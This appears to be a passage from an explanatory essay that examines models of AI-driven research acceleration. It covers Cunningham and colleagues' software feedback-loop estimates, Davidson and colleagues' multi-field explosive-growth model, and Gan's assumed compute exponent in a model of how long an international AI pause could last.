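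### Has self-sustaining acceleration already begun?

Cunningham and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the present, assuming an r of 1. Each log point of software efficiency adds about 6.5 ECI points. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity over 16 ECI points, or about 9 percent per point, which implies a feedback loop with a strength of about 0.56. For the loop to reach a strength of 1, each ECI point would have to add at least 0.154 log points (1/6.5) to research effort, or roughly 15 percent.

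Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. On these figures, acceleration would be self-sustaining only if switching from the older model to the newer one raised Anthropic's research effort by 15 percent.

The 9 percent figure is based on the assumption that a gain in engineers' productivity raises research effort by the same percentage. If labour is only one-third of research effort, each ECI point adds about 3 percent to that effort, and the strength of the loop falls to 0.19.

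The 9 percent is also an average over more than a year, and AI's usefulness to researchers has probably been rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight ECI points, the recent figure would be about 17 percent, above the threshold. If labour is one-third of research effort, the whole gain would have to have come within the last three points to exceed the threshold. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that the loop is too weak over the period as a whole, but this is less certain for the most recent models.

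One can check the answer without a survey. In the model, one ECI point raises research effort by γ times the share of research spending that goes to inference compute, where γ measures how much AI labour a more capable model adds per copy. With γ between 0.15 and 0.3, reaching the threshold takes a share of 51 to 103 percent (the excess over 100 comes from rounding). When r is 1, the required share is 1 divided by the exchange rate between training and inference compute. Rates of 1 to 2 require 50 to 100 percent. The newer benchmark comparison gives rates of 0.7 to 1.2, which require at least 83 percent.

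Human salaries and experiments still take up a large part of research budgets, so inference seems unlikely to have a share of one-half or more today. This agrees with the survey-based answer, but both calculations use the same r, so an error in r would make both wrong.

The check leaves out a feedback loop in which better software also reduces the compute needed to run each AI researcher, so the same chips can run more of them. If inference becomes more efficient at the same rate as training, the required share falls to between one-third and one-half. Cunningham and colleagues add this loop in an appendix but argue that it is currently weak, because AI agents working on the NanoGPT speedrun stopped finding improvements after a few thousand dollars of spending.

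### Adding hardware and the wider economy

A threshold for software alone can be too strict, because AI can also improve chips and earn money that pays for more research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research fields in which research and automation in one field can make researchers in other fields more productive, and higher output can finance more research in every field. Growth becomes explosive if these feedbacks together overcome diminishing returns.

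Suppose that a 1 percent improvement in software speeds up software progress by 0.8 percent, and a 1 percent improvement in hardware speeds up hardware progress by 0.7 percent. Software falls short of the threshold of 1 by 0.2, and hardware by 0.3. Suppose also that a 1 percent improvement in either one speeds up progress in the other by 0.3 percent. Both accelerate if the product of the shortfalls is smaller than the product of the cross-effects. Here 0.2 × 0.3 is 0.06 and 0.3 × 0.3 is 0.09, so both accelerate.

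With more than two fields, the modeller puts these elasticities into a matrix. Growth accelerates if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, a measure of its overall strength, is above 1. A software study that finds r below 1 therefore doesn't settle whether growth will accelerate once hardware and investment can respond.

Cunningham and colleagues write out the condition for an economy in which output pays for compute and data. Leaving data aside, their loop strength of 0.56 can be combined with an r of 1 and compute at two-thirds of research spending:

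0.56 + 6.5y + (6.5 × 2/3)y > 1

Here y is the log gain in output from one more ECI point. The 6.5y term represents spending on training compute, and the last term represents spending on research compute. The condition holds if y is above about 0.04, which means each ECI point raises output by more than about 4 percent.

A gain of 4 percent per point is large for a whole economy. Sixteen points would almost double GDP, yet in a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had so far had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment. For a single AI company, 4 percent more revenue per point looks easy to achieve, since revenue at such companies has roughly tripled each year. But revenue also grows as more customers adopt existing models, and investors pay for much of the companies' spending, so y is hard to measure for a company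 as well.

Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. When they automated all software research and 5 percent of research in other fields, growth became infinite within six years. The mechanism is persuasive, but the timing depends on every link in the network. Cunningham and colleagues count five additional elasticities that their version of the economic condition would require, and there is little direct evidence on how output responds to capability.

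### An exponent that nobody estimated

Sometimes a modeller has no suitable evidence for an exponent and has to assume a value. Gan (2026) does this in *Agreements Have a Clock*, which models how long two rival countries could sustain an agreement to pause frontier AI when either might secretly continue. In the model, progress in capability is proportional to research compute raised to the power 0.5, so four times the compute doubles the pace. Gan labels the exponent "assumed" in the table of inputs and says there that the numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates of national capabilities or catastrophe risk.

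Compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so with an exponent of 0.5, research capacity doubles every year. The longer the pause lasts, therefore, the faster a country that breaks the agreement could catch up. In the example, the follower needs 12 months to catch a halted leader at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months once the pause has lasted two years. The catch-up time falls below 6.9 months in month 18.9, and from then on the burden of deterring a breach exceeds the benefit of cooperation.

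The assumed exponent can support the direction of this argument, because at any positive value growing compute shortens the time left to respond, all else being equal. The exponent can also support comparisons within the scenario, such as Gan's finding that halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, though the size of the gain may change with the exponent.

Gan's model can't support month 18.9 as a forecast. Research capacity has roughly tripled by then, but the same growth would take until about month 38 with an exponent of 0.25, or about month 9 with an exponent of 1. These dates are rough, because Gan would have to refit the rest of the model for each exponent, but the spread is wide enough to change what a government would do.

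Gan assumes an exponent and chooses several other parameters so that the scenario reproduces an 18-month period of rapid progress and a 12-month catch-up time. These targets are another group's judgements. The fitted values are given to five or six decimal places, but they are only as reliable as the targets and the assumed exponent.

Gan also could not simply borrow an exponent from the studies of computer vision or from researchers' guesses about working with less compute. The model's output is an index of capability that runs from 0, when AI can automate machine learning engineering, to 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Nobody has measured how quickly research compute moves a laboratory along that scale.
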